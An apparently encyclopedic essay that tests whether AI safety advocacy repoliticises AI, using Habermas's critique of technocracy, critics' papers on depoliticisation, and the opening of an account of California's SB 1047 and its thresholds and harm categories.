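# Has AI safety advocacy made AI political again? Law, polls and protest against Habermas's critique of technocracy

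## Habermas on experts, the public and democratic decision

AI safety advocacy is public campaigning and lobbying to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It is distinct from technical safety research and from the policies AI companies write for themselves. Between 2024 and 2026, advocates wrote bills, published opinion polls, marched, and demanded public control of the companies that build the most capable systems. Critics object that AI safety turns political questions about AI into technical ones for experts. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called this depoliticisation, which means taking a question out of public argument and choice by presenting it as technical, necessary or already settled. One reply is that advocates have instead returned AI to public argument and decision. Whether that reply holds depends on what Habermas thought had gone wrong between experts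 and citizens, and how he thought it could be fixed.

Habermas (1929–2026) belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of social theorists around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. His first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), traced how newspapers, coffee houses and public meetings gave private people in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe a place to argue about common affairs, and how large corporations and commercial media later turned those people into consumers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, from his early essays to his late criticism of the European Union he sought an account of democratic legitimacy that could stand up to technocracy. Nicholls (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*, deliberately calls him a philosopher of the twentieth century.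 When Habermas wrote about experts in the 1960s, he had in mind economic planning, the welfare state and military research, not private laboratories whose own directors warn the public about their products. His concepts therefore need some adjustment before they fit AI.

### The argument of 1968

The technocracy thesis is Habermas's claim that treating political questions as technical ones justifies rule by experts and keeps citizens out of the decision. Habermas himself used the German term, *Technokratiethese*, for the view he was attacking, that expert government is unavoidable. Habermas (1968) developed his own claim in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'"), in answer to Herbert Marcuse, an older Frankfurt School theorist. Marcuse held that modern technology is itself a form of domination, and he was at times tempted by the idea that liberation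 would require a different science. Habermas saw no such alternative. He argued that people will need technology as long as they live by work, and that the technology they need is roughly the kind they have. He thought the problem was that one type of human action had begun to crowd out another.

He called the two types work and interaction. Work, in his broad sense, means choosing effective means to a given end, under technical rules based on empirical knowledge. Interaction means acting together under norms that at least two people understand and recognise. The rules differ in what happens when someone breaks them. If a builder ignores what is known about loads, the wall will collapse regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas the only consequence of breaking a promise is how other people react. The rule about promises holds only as long as people keep recognising it.

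These correspond to two kinds of political question, technical and practical. Habermas (1968) distinguishes them most plainly in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture for a summer school on the Yugoslav island of Korčula. Technical questions concern how to organise and choose between means when the goal is already fixed. Practical questions, in the old philosophical sense of "practical", concern the norms of collective life, which people can accept or reject for good reasons. For example, how to lower unemployment by two points is a technical question, while whether a society should make a person's standing depend on having a job is a practical one.

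Habermas used these terms to ask how rulers justify their rule. In traditional societies, they appealed to myth, religion or metaphysics. Under liberal capitalism, the market replaced these as the justification. If people exchange goods and labour for things of equal value, the resulting distribution looks fair and no ruler has to answer for it. A seemingly apolitical economic order could therefore justify the political order.

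On Habermas's account, markets left to themselves produced crises that endangered the whole system, and from the last quarter of the nineteenth century governments used social and economic policy to steady it. A government that manages the economy cannot easily disclaim responsibility for the outcome, so the market could no longer serve to justify the social order. Governments could not go back to religion and tradition either, because these had lost their authority. Instead they offered what Habermas calls a substitute programme: a minimum of welfare, some security of employment and income, and the chance to rise through school and personal achievement. In return, the population stayed loyal to an economy that remained privately owned.

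To keep that promise, a government has to maintain growth and prevent whatever might interrupt it. Politics then takes on what Habermas calls a negative character, aimed at removing malfunctions and avoiding risks to the system. He took the point from the sociologist Claus Offe, who described such politics as obedience to an unending series of "avoidance imperatives". Ministers ask how to prevent the next recession and which instruments will do it, but no one in office needs to ask what the growth is for.

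Habermas grants that solving a technical task does not depend on public discussion. Discussion might even get in the way, because people who start by talking about interest rates may go on to ask why private owners control investment, or who decided how the state distributes its compensations. A politics of system maintenance therefore depends on a population that does not discuss such matters. The public sphere is the network of media, associations and everyday talk in which citizens form opinions on common matters. It gradually loses its function as practical questions disappear from politics.

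Habermas, crediting Marcuse, argues that voters in these societies accepted this because technology and science had taken on the role of an ideology. Industrial research and state-commissioned research, chiefly military, had joined science, technology and commerce into a single system, and economic growth really had come to depend on it. This made it easy to believe that technical progress follows a logic of its own, which produces *Sachzwänge*, objective necessities that any sensible government must obey. If that were so, citizens would have no reason to deliberate about goals, though they could still choose, every few years, between rival teams to run the administration.

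Habermas thought this step was a mistake. He argued that social interests still set the direction and pace of technical progress, but are harder to see because they now coincide with a general interest in keeping the system going. The mistake is also unusually hard to correct because technocratic thinking, unlike older ideologies, offers no picture of a just life that critics could compare with reality.

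Habermas did not have much evidence for this thesis, and he said so. He offered a scheme of interpretation, admitted that an essay could not seriously test it, and called his own historical generalisations inadmissible except as illustrations. He also wrote that nobody anywhere had even begun to carry out the technocratic programme. When he later allowed an English translation of the Korčula lecture, he stipulated that readers take its remarks on technocratic ideology as a reply to particular West German writers of the 1960s, namely Hans Freyer, Helmut Schelsky and Arnold Gehlen. It seems fairest to treat the thesis as the description of a way of arguing. Somebody may argue that way wherever experts advise governments, but one has to check in each case whether anybody does.

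*Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi, 2023) examines a different objection, from the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, who thinks Habermas was too uncritical of technology itself. If technology is just the human species gaining control of its surroundings, then it is neutral and only its uses can be criticised. Feenberg replies that designers build contestable values into their designs, and that a theory which treats design as neutral cannot open those values to discussion. Oraldi partly defends Habermas, arguing that he was wrong to equate technology with means-to-end reasoning but that the rest of his theory can be kept without that equation. Feenberg's objection has some force for AI. A developer who decides which requests a model refuses is building a value judgement into a technical product, and a parliament could debate the uses of AI at length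 without addressing any decision of this kind.

### What it means to repoliticise

Habermas used the word "repoliticise" in two easily confused senses. In the 1968 essay he wrote that state intervention had repoliticised the framework of society, meaning that governments had taken over matters the market used to settle. The population can still be depoliticised in this sense of the word, because a ministry can take charge of a question and then settle it among its own specialists.

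The other sense concerns citizens. Towards the end of the essay, Habermas called for public and unrestricted discussion, free from domination, of whether the principles and norms people act on are suitable and desirable, given what technical progress does to social life. He wanted this discussion at every level of political decision-making, including decisions that people had made political again. He cared whether a society chooses the possibilities it can actually want, and did not see using every available technical possibility as a goal in itself. He added that a theorist can only pose this question and that the answer has to come from the discussion.

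The last section of the essay places the new conflict in the public sphere administered by the mass media, because the confusion of technical with practical questions has to be maintained there daily. The Korčula lecture identifies certain groups of university and school students as the people who might begin it. For the time being, Habermas thought, only they showed a potential to "repoliticize the withered public sphere". He thought workers had largely accepted income and leisure as compensation. Deprived groups had legitimate claims, but the system did not depend on their labour, so they could appeal to it but could not force concessions by withdrawing their co-operation.

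He conceded that his reasons were odd for a writer in the Marxist tradition. The students were privileged. The first American studies of student activists found that most came from higher-status families without money worries, and rather often from parents who shared their critical views. A government could not satisfy them with a larger share of income or free time, because they objected to the idea that income and free time could make up for having no say. Habermas thought the whole arrangement suppressed people's interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depend, and he saw that interest behind the students' protest.

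To repoliticise an issue is to bring back the excluded questions about goals. Protest does what Habermas hoped for if it gets people arguing about those goals, which a demand for more competent management leaves unchanged. He did not accept every method of protest, however. At a 1967 conference in Hannover, he accused the student leader Rudi Dutschke of "left fascism" because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that extra-legal direct action could easily lead to violence. Mueller-Doohm records in *For and against protest* that Habermas later admitted the remark had been somewhat out of place, but maintained that he had meant it as an insider's criticism of the movement's methods.

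### Three ways for experts and politicians to work together

A few years before the essay on technology, in "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", Habermas sorted the relations between science and politics into three models: decisionist, technocratic and pragmatist. Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, dates them to 1963 and applies them to the prevention of alcohol problems in Switzerland. The Swiss cantons, the country's member states, have wide powers in this field and use them very differently, which makes them easy to compare. Suppose a canton has to decide how late shops may sell alcohol.

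In the decisionist model, politicians who know little of the science make the decisions, and a professional administration under their control carries them out. The cantonal government, for example, weighs the shopkeepers' takings and the freedom of adults against drunkenness in the streets, decides, and tells the health department to enforce a closing hour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the model assumes that political values are brute preferences that no argument could change, and that leaders can therefore only choose between them or add them up. Voters applaud or grumble afterwards, and any approval they give is acclamation, meaning approval of a position they had no part in shaping.

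Under the technocratic model, the administration is highly specialised and well informed, and it dominates the politicians. The health department, for example, uses hourly hospital admissions to work out which closing time for alcohol sales would reduce admissions most, and gives the government a figure. A minister who rejected it would look ignorant. The figure still contains a value judgement, since somebody chose to count admissions and not, say, a shift worker's wish to buy a beer on the way home. But nobody discusses that judgement, because everybody treats the goal as given.

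In the pragmatist model, politicians and experts work together without a hierarchy and revise ends and means in light of each other. The officials show what each closing hour would do. The politicians answer that the figures leave out domestic violence, researchers collect the missing data, and the new data change the politicians' minds about what the rule should achieve. Of the three models, only this one leaves room for the public. This mattered to Habermas, who objected that the other two make public deliberation superfluous. In the canton, residents, shopkeepers and people who used to drink too much could dispute how the officials and the government have defined the problem.

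In Sager's survey of the cantons, administrators and scientists did better than a reader of Habermas might expect. Cantons where administrators dominated had a broad and adequate policy design. Output, meaning the services the canton provided, was higher where either scientists or politicians had strong influence. Overall, cantons with a dominant administration and close ties between it and the scientific community did best. The survey covers a single policy field in one small country, and it measures performance. Habermas's objection concerns who may choose the goals against which performance is measured, so the result does not refute it. But where experts run a field well, the case for including everybody else in its decisions has to rest on something other than the failures of experts.

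### Centre, periphery and the public sphere

Unrestricted discussion at every level is a lot to ask of a country of eighty million people. Habermas's mature political theory, set out in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), instead divides the labour between two levels of deliberation, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces back to a sketch in his early work. Parliaments, courts, administrative agencies and the government form the centre of the political system and make binding decisions. The public sphere forms the periphery and has no power to make such decisions.

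In his 2006 lecture *Political Communication in Media Society*, Habermas applied this division to a society that gets its politics through the media. He distinguishes the influence that people at the periphery have from power, which belongs to offices and authorises collectively binding decisions. Influence is a soft pressure on minds, and it acts both on a government that watches public opinion closely and on the audiences among whom that opinion arose. Elections connect the two zones.

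Deliberation, the exchange of reasons about what to do, has three functions in this scheme. It gathers relevant issues, the information they require and possible interpretations of them. It then works through these contributions with arguments for and against. Finally, it produces reasoned yes and no positions, which should determine the outcome of correctly made decisions. Habermas expects the political public sphere to serve mainly the first function, preparing the agenda, while the institutions at the centre do most of the work of the other two.

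This standard is much more lenient than that of the 1968 essay, and the difference matters for judging any campaign. Under the later standard, a protest that puts a neglected issue before parliament has done much of the periphery's job, even though placards are a poor way to weigh objections. Under the earlier standard, the same protest has achieved little until protesters and onlookers begin to argue about which ends to pursue.

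Habermas asks for considered public opinion, which he distinguishes from polled opinion. Polled opinion is the sum of individuals' separate answers to a survey question, while considered public opinion has passed through public argument for and against. Considered opinions are always plural. They are the interpretations of a disputed issue that large, conflicting parts of the population find most plausible in light of the available information, and they set the range of decisions that citizens would accept as legitimate. They are possible because the public sphere is reflexive, meaning that everyone can re-examine what passes for public opinion and change their mind about it.

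Habermas cites small studies that suggest argument can change opinions in this way. The political scientist Michael Neblo asked people for their views on issues such as affirmative action and flat taxes. Five weeks later he had them debate the same issues in groups and reach collective decisions, and after another five weeks he asked each of them again. Opinions moved in one direction and did not polarise, and the groups' final decisions differed considerably from what their members had first thought. In British Columbia, 160 people drawn at random from the voters' lists spent six weekends learning about electoral reform and deciding between three proposals. Habermas says that small samples lend only limited support to a theory about whole nations. In both cases, too, organisers had arranged for the participants to hear one another out, and a national controversy has no such organisers.

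Any political public sphere must include journalists, who select and edit what the rest of the public hears, and politicians. Habermas adds five other types of actor.

| Type | Role in public debate |
|---|---|
| Lobbyists | Represent special interest groups |
| Advocates | Represent general interests, or stand in for marginalised groups that cannot voice their own effectively |
| Experts | Have recognised professional or scientific knowledge of a special area and give advice when others invite it |
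| Moral entrepreneurs | Draw public attention to issues they believe others have neglected |
| Intellectuals | Have a personal reputation, for instance as writers or academics, and join in unasked to promote general interests |

Expert, moral entrepreneur, advocate and lobbyist are roles, and one person can hold several. A computer scientist who answers a committee's questions about how a model works is there as an expert. A scientist who then starts a petition because the danger gets too little attention is acting as a moral entrepreneur, though the audience may still trust them as an expert. The line between advocate and lobbyist is also open to dispute, since almost every organisation that wants something from a legislature says it serves the general interest.

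These types of actor have unequal power. Politicians supply the media with by far the most material. Organised special interests have money and professional techniques, and public interest groups increasingly copy those techniques. Actors from civil society are in the weakest position. Habermas nevertheless holds that strategic campaigning can contribute to public debate. Even powerful players must follow the rules if they want to get anywhere, and where the rules are right, their efforts will add issues, facts and arguments. Judging a campaign's democratic worth therefore requires looking at the rules it operated under and what it added to the debate, not just whether it had wealthy backers or a public relations firm.

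In Habermas's view, the rules are right if two conditions hold. One is that the media regulate themselves by their own professional code and are independent of government, business and other organised interests. He gives three examples of media that lacked this independence. In post-war Italy, each of the large parties filled the posts at one of the three public television channels, which secured some variety of opinion but did not make the channels independent. Before and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American press offered no serious alternative to the White House's framing. Silvio Berlusconi used a private media empire to win office, then used both the empire and the office to protect his fortune. Habermas considers a less spectacular kind of failure more normal. When a policy on the environment or health insurance affects the interests of major corporations, they make a concentrated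 effort to turn economic power into political influence, with measurable results. He adds that communities of scholars, such as the Chicago school, can act as intermediaries.

The other condition is feedback between elite debate and civil society. Habermas accepts that an elite largely conducts public debate in the media, but he requires that citizens be able to voice the problems they live with and respond to what the elite makes of them. Poverty and cultural exclusion cut many people off from this exchange. Commercial pressure damages it for the rest by turning political programmes into entertainment that replaces issues with personalities, drama and simple quarrels. Habermas called this situation "troubling, to say the least". He answered the familiar finding that the average citizen knows little about politics with research on mental short cuts, according to which people can reason sensibly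 about political choices without knowing many facts.

Both conditions have probably become harder to meet since 2006. In a later article on digital media, Habermas wrote that internet companies threaten the economic basis of newspapers and journalism. He also conjectured that people who get their information only from social media settle into fragmented, half-public circles that distort their view of the public sphere. If he is right about this, a campaign can reach millions of people without reaching anyone who disagrees with it.

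### Four questions for the cases

Four questions derived from these texts serve as this reference's working tests. Habermas drew up no such list, and another reader could derive a different one.

- Opening: does the action bring a matter that experts or firms have settled under public decision?
- Definition: can the people whom the action mobilises change what counts as the problem?
- Reasons: do people exchange arguments, or does somebody merely collect their approval?
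- Effect: does opinion reach a binding decision, and can people reopen that decision later?

The test of opening comes from Habermas's distinction between technical and practical questions. A case passes if citizens or their representatives can now reject something that engineers, officials or company boards used to decide among themselves. Applying the test requires some caution because "repoliticise" has two senses. A law that moves a decision from a company to a government agency gives the state control of it, but whether citizens gain anything depends on how the agency decides and who can be heard there.

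The Swiss closing hour shows why Definition needs its own question. A canton may hold a lively public vote on whether the hour should be ten o'clock or midnight after the health department has already decided that the problem is hospital admissions. Residents who think the problem is cheap supermarket spirits, or that teenagers have nowhere else to go, cannot use their vote to say so. The 2006 lecture lists specifying interpretations among the public sphere's own tasks, and the pragmatist model depends on experts being open to correction about ends. The difficulty is greatest with an expert-defined risk, a danger whose existence, size and description the public learns mainly from specialists. Although a vote cannot correct a toxicologist's figures, people can still dispute which harms belong in the calculation, who should bear them, and what would be worth giving up to avoid them.

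Under Reasons, argument contrasts with acclamation. Signatures, attendance figures and survey percentages show that people agree with a text somebody else wrote, but not that the signers met an objection or that the organisers changed a demand in response to a supporter or an opponent. Habermas assigns the periphery a limited task, so it would be unfair to expect a balanced debate at every rally. It is still fair to ask whether people argued for and against the demand somewhere along the way, in the press, in committee hearings or within the movement, and whether anybody changed position as a result.

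The demand for effect comes from Habermas's distinction between influence and power. A march or an open letter has influence at most, and only an institution at the centre of the political system can turn influence into a binding rule. The demand that people be able to reopen the decision comes from the reflexive character of public opinion. It also comes from the quarrel of 1968, because a decision presented as an objective necessity is not open to a second vote. For example, a closing hour proposed by experts meets this demand if the canton's voters can later repeal it, but even a popular closing hour fails if the health department declares it beyond discussion.

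## The charge that AI safety removes politics, and the reply

Critics of AI safety rarely deny that the public now argues about AI, but they object that the argument leaves citizens little to decide. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) uses a definition that political scientists have applied to disputes over European government. A subject becomes politicised when people care about it more, more of them join the argument, and their positions move further apart. AI has met that definition since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet the paper calls the way commentators use the idea of AI a "depoliticising political mechanism", because it draws the public into a dispute but leaves the decisions to self-appointed judges. Other critics reach similar conclusions from quite different evidence.

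### The evidence for the charge

Garibay-Petersen and her or his co-authors' material consists of 31 English-language texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT appeared.

The texts are blog posts, interviews, manifestos and papers by prominent commentators on technology. Thirteen came from enthusiasts, ten from "catastrophists" who expect disaster, and five from critics of both camps, while three presented several views. The paper identifies recurring themes, checks the technical claims against AI research, and then examines how each way of talking affects politics.

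One of their examples is a one-sentence statement from 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that such appeals speak for "humanity" as if everyone stood to lose alike. People organise politically around divisions, for instance as workers whose jobs are at risk or as applicants rejected by hiring software, and an appeal to the whole species gives them no division to organise around. Descriptions of AI as a force escaping its makers have a similar effect. They imply that the technology sets its own course and citizens can only react, when in fact engineers and investors chose that course. Talk of an emergency also usually puts parliaments at a disadvantage, because it favours whoever can act fastest.

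A danger can threaten everybody, but people would still differ over what to give up to avoid it, and the word "humanity" hides that disagreement. The paper's sample, however, cannot show how common these ways of talking are, because the authors chose the texts for their influence. It also groups company executives with campaigners. Much of the technical evidence concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model that struggled with arithmetic and with programming problems newer than its training data. Later models have made that evidence outdated, which weakens the claim that calls for urgent action lack a technical foundation. The authors nevertheless repeated their verdict in a February notice from the London School of Economics, *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026). Their political point can hold without the technical one, because even an accurate warning can leave citizens with nothing to do but comply.

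*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares only three texts, one from each camp. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation focused on extinction risk, represents those who fear extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents those who want faster development, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present harms. The paper examines what future the writers of each text want, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much room remains for human choice.

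MIRI's writers warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, and they propose an international "off switch" for its development. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that this solution "implicitly privileges technocratic governance and centralised global coordination". They infer rule by experts from a demand for central control, but elected governments could negotiate such a treaty and parliaments could ratify it. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that MIRI sees collective political will as the only way out, which would be an unusual position for a technocrat. They also find determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed path unless somebody intervenes drastically, in all three texts, including DAIR's, so it is not particular to AI safety.

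*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a position paper for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, criticises how effective altruists and longtermists compare dangers. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible by careful calculation, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Both schools have many followers in AI safety. They compare dangers by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future. A 1 per cent chance of extinction then amounts to an expected loss of 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive, which outweighs any complaint about unfair hiring. Anyone who accepts this calculation has already settled on preventing extinction as the goal, and only the technical question of how to lower its probability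 remains.

Loi and colleagues object that the 1 per cent comes from experts' personal judgements, whereas the probabilities of coin flips come from repeated trials. They add that the formula leaves out dignity and rights, so a calculation that looks neutral favours one moral theory. They support the charge of undue influence with funding figures and the careers of a few people. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This evidence shows access, but not how anyone used it. People who fear that AI will kill them and their children also don't need a calculation about trillions of future lives to make their case. They can appeal to a right to life as readily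 as AlgorithmWatch can.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied how people come to share such ideas. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community maintains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their opening example, an imaginary computer science student gets their worries, career and standards of evidence from this community: the student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the group's favourite forums.

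Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed, who said that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some computer science professors took grants from his foundation to free themselves from teaching, and did not ask what ideas lay behind the money. Several insiders also worry that the field is a closed circle. Experts interviewed for *Big picture AI safety* in 2023 and 2024 counted insularity and neglect of policy among its mistakes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. This insularity helps explain who defined the risk, but it only partly supports the charge that AI safety removes politics, because a closed circle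 can still hand its conclusions to the public for a decision.

Some critics care more about motive. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence a strategy for power. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look indispensable as guardians. In his view, even people who speak of "alignment", the effort to make AI do what humans want, are assuming that the challenge is "technical rather than political". His strongest example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set safety aside when it conflicts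 with the interests of capital. He offers no systematic data, and the episode supports his opponents equally well, because those who advocate regulation also say that a company's own board cannot restrain it.

Habermas's theory of communication can be used to test such suspicions. Speakers who want to convince others rather than merely steer them claim that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms their listeners can accept. Listeners can challenge any of these claims and, if one fails, treat the speech as strategic.

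When the head of an AI company warns that AI could end human life, critics can question the warning's truth, the speaker's truthfulness, or the warning's rightness. The objection that no machine could be intelligent in the way a person is seems a weak challenge to its truth, because the danger depends on what a system can do, and AI systems can do far more than when critics first raised the objection. Critics have better grounds to doubt the speaker's truthfulness if the speaker profits when the technology looks powerful, or lobbies in private against rules praised in public. But an executive's motives are not evidence of those of a nurse who joins a march. Rightness concerns whose norms count when companies in a few rich countries build systems for the rest of the world. A warning could fail all three tests and still open a decision to the public, since people who are mistaken or self-interested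 can also start a political argument.

### Technical research, company policy and public advocacy

Critics often use "AI safety" for three activities. Technical alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Company safety policy is the rules developers set themselves for testing and releasing models. Public advocacy is the effort to change what governments and voters do. People in the field also disagree about its boundaries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, a study of biased hiring software would qualify. They find that the view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

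Even careful critics can easily confuse different groups. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) partly credit Andreessen with bringing fear of AI catastrophe to the centre of American policymaking, though he complains of "incorrect claims of AI risk" and wants companies to build as fast as they can. Their main study is much more precise. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 233 items on AI and existential risk, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and read 81 closely. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions and company power on which any advanced AI would depend. One exception compared AI beyond human control with a corporate market that already manipulates individuals.

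The omission of company power has a long history. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Wiener described a conflict between a machine and its designers, but left out the company that owns the machine. It is fair to criticize a research literature for this omission, but it does not follow that a campaign against a named company also overlooks company power.

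The criticisms reach the three activities to different degrees:

| Criticism | Technical research | Company policy | Public advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave out company power and infrastructure (Bareis and colleagues) | Direct evidence from 81 papers | Outside the study | Outside the study |
| Warnings make companies look indispensable (O’Sullivan) | Applies where research gives companies moral cover | Main target | Weak against campaigns to restrain companies |
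| A close-knit community defines the problem (*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*) | Main target | Applies through the staff companies hire | Applies where campaigners adopt the definition unchanged |
| Calculations about the far future outweigh present claims (Loi and colleagues) | Applies through grants | Applies where companies put distant risks first | Applies only to campaigns that use the calculation |
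| Appeals to humanity and urgency narrow public choice (Garibay-Petersen and colleagues) | Mostly indirect | Applies to executives' statements | Direct, since the sample includes campaign texts |
| Central global control favours technocracy (Oldenburg and Papyshev) | Mostly indirect | Outside the study | Direct for MIRI, from one text |

O'Sullivan's accusation mostly does not apply to campaigners for a halt, because company leaders who use fear to escape regulation want the opposite of what the campaigners want. It still applies in part, since someone who exaggerates a model's power to frighten the public may also be helping to sell it. The more serious difficulty for advocates is that a campaign can be independent of every company and still repeat an account of the danger that a small community of specialists wrote.

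### The reply

Some people in AI safety accept that the field has been too technical and conclude that it should become political. For example, *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, a blog post from the AI safety group AISIG, argues that deciding what counts as "safe" AI is a political choice because somebody has to weigh efficiency against privacy, or economic growth against the environment. The argument rests on the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's view that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in it, and that citizens must be able to oppose the outcome. AI affects virtually everyone, while a few companies and states control it.

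The author also answers the objection that ordinary people know too little about AI to govern it. Developers tend to overlook what their systems do to users, and in a 2025 study Barnett and colleagues developed a method for bringing lay people's knowledge of such effects into policymaking. AISIG recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot and learn about AI before deliberating, and governing bodies on which experts sit beside affected communities. These proposals would let citizens help shape policy rather than only endorse it.

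To say that AI safety must be political is not yet to say that advocates have made it so, and the reply to the critics needs the second claim. In Habermas's terms, the reply is a reconstruction with no single author. It goes like this:

1. People depoliticise a question when they present it as technical, necessary or already settled.
2. Companies and specialists have largely decided among themselves how fast to develop the most capable AI and which dangers to accept.
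3. Public advocates take these decisions to legislatures, voters and the streets, and demand binding rules, including the option of not building a system at all.
4. Anyone who brings a closed decision before people with the power to reject it returns that decision to public argument and choice.
5. Public AI safety advocacy therefore repoliticises AI, even if technical research and company policy do not.

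The first premise restates what depoliticisation means. Critics can hardly reject the second, because many of them say the same thing. O'Sullivan complains that society has let a small group of technologists determine its future, and that people who think artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities in every area) is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Campaigners for a ban are putting that question to governments.

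Premise 3 is not true of all advocates. Qureshi, summarising a 2026 podcast interview on AI and politics, reports that the safety community is split over whether broad political campaigns would distract from the biggest risks. The interviewee thought that broad politics and precise policymaking could coexist. Some experts in *Big picture AI safety* had listed misguided advocacy for a pause among the field's mistakes. Some advocates would also rather brief a senator's staff than address a crowd, and they may obtain a binding rule without involving the public.

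### Politicising a subject and democratising it

The critics' strongest objection is to premise 4. Public attention can grow, new groups can join in, and opinion can polarise while a small circle of experts still decides what the dispute is about. Those changes would be enough to politicise a subject, but to democratise it, people must also be able to redescribe the problem, add goals the experts left out, and refuse the options on offer.

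For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed special duties on companies that trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that such a threshold rests on the assumption that more computing power means more capability and therefore more potential harm, and that this assumption pushes aside questions about work and economic power. If Congress spent a year fighting over whether to raise or lower the number, newspapers would cover the fight, the parties would take opposite sides, and AI would be thoroughly politicised. But a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates could join either side and the debate still wouldn't cover conditions in the warehouse. The worker would be in much the same position as the Swiss residents who may vote only on the closing hour.

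Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the cosmocracy of certainty*, take this objection further. They observe that calls for regulation generally treat AI as a finished object, a single force that outruns what the public and policymakers can understand, and that critics of AI often do the same. Such calls tend not to specify which company is building which kind of system. If Braun and Zanotti are right, a law against "dangerous AI" might pass after a lively debate without anyone having asked whether AI had to take that form.

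DAIR's research philosophy suggests what opening the definition as well would require. Its community collaborators help formulate the problem, design and carry out the research, and publish the findings, and DAIR holds that they should be paid for this work. They may also conclude that nobody should build the system. A research project can work this way because the people concerned are few enough to meet. A national campaign cannot consult every supporter on every sentence, but it could still publish its draft demands, answer objections and revise the drafts.

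The rejoinder would be too broad if it ruled out every cause that began with experts. The writers at AlgorithmWatch and the academics who read manifestos are also specialists with views about which harms should come first. However, a rejected job applicant can notice the rejection and may suspect the software, while nobody has experienced the extinction that campaigners fear, so the public depends more on specialists to describe it. Citizens can still argue, for instance over who should have the power to stop a company. The rejoinder succeeds against a campaign whose supporters can only accept or decline what the specialists wrote, but fails if a demand, a threshold or a definition changed because somebody outside the specialists' circle objected.

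## California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have legally required the developers of the largest AI models to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature publishes each version of a bill, along with committee analyses that quote supporters and opponents, so readers can check whether outsiders changed a threshold or definition that specialists had written.

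### What the bill required

The bill dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and identified them by the computing used to train them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered developers that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, at a computing cost above $100 million. Another company could take over the responsibility by fine-tuning such a model (adjusting it through further training) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill's targets as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" and reported that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the main threshold.

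Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with little human oversight and doing what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
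- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Under SB 1047, harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill's list of harms also left out injuries that Californians could already blame on software, such as unfair rejection by a hiring program, no matter how many people suffered them.

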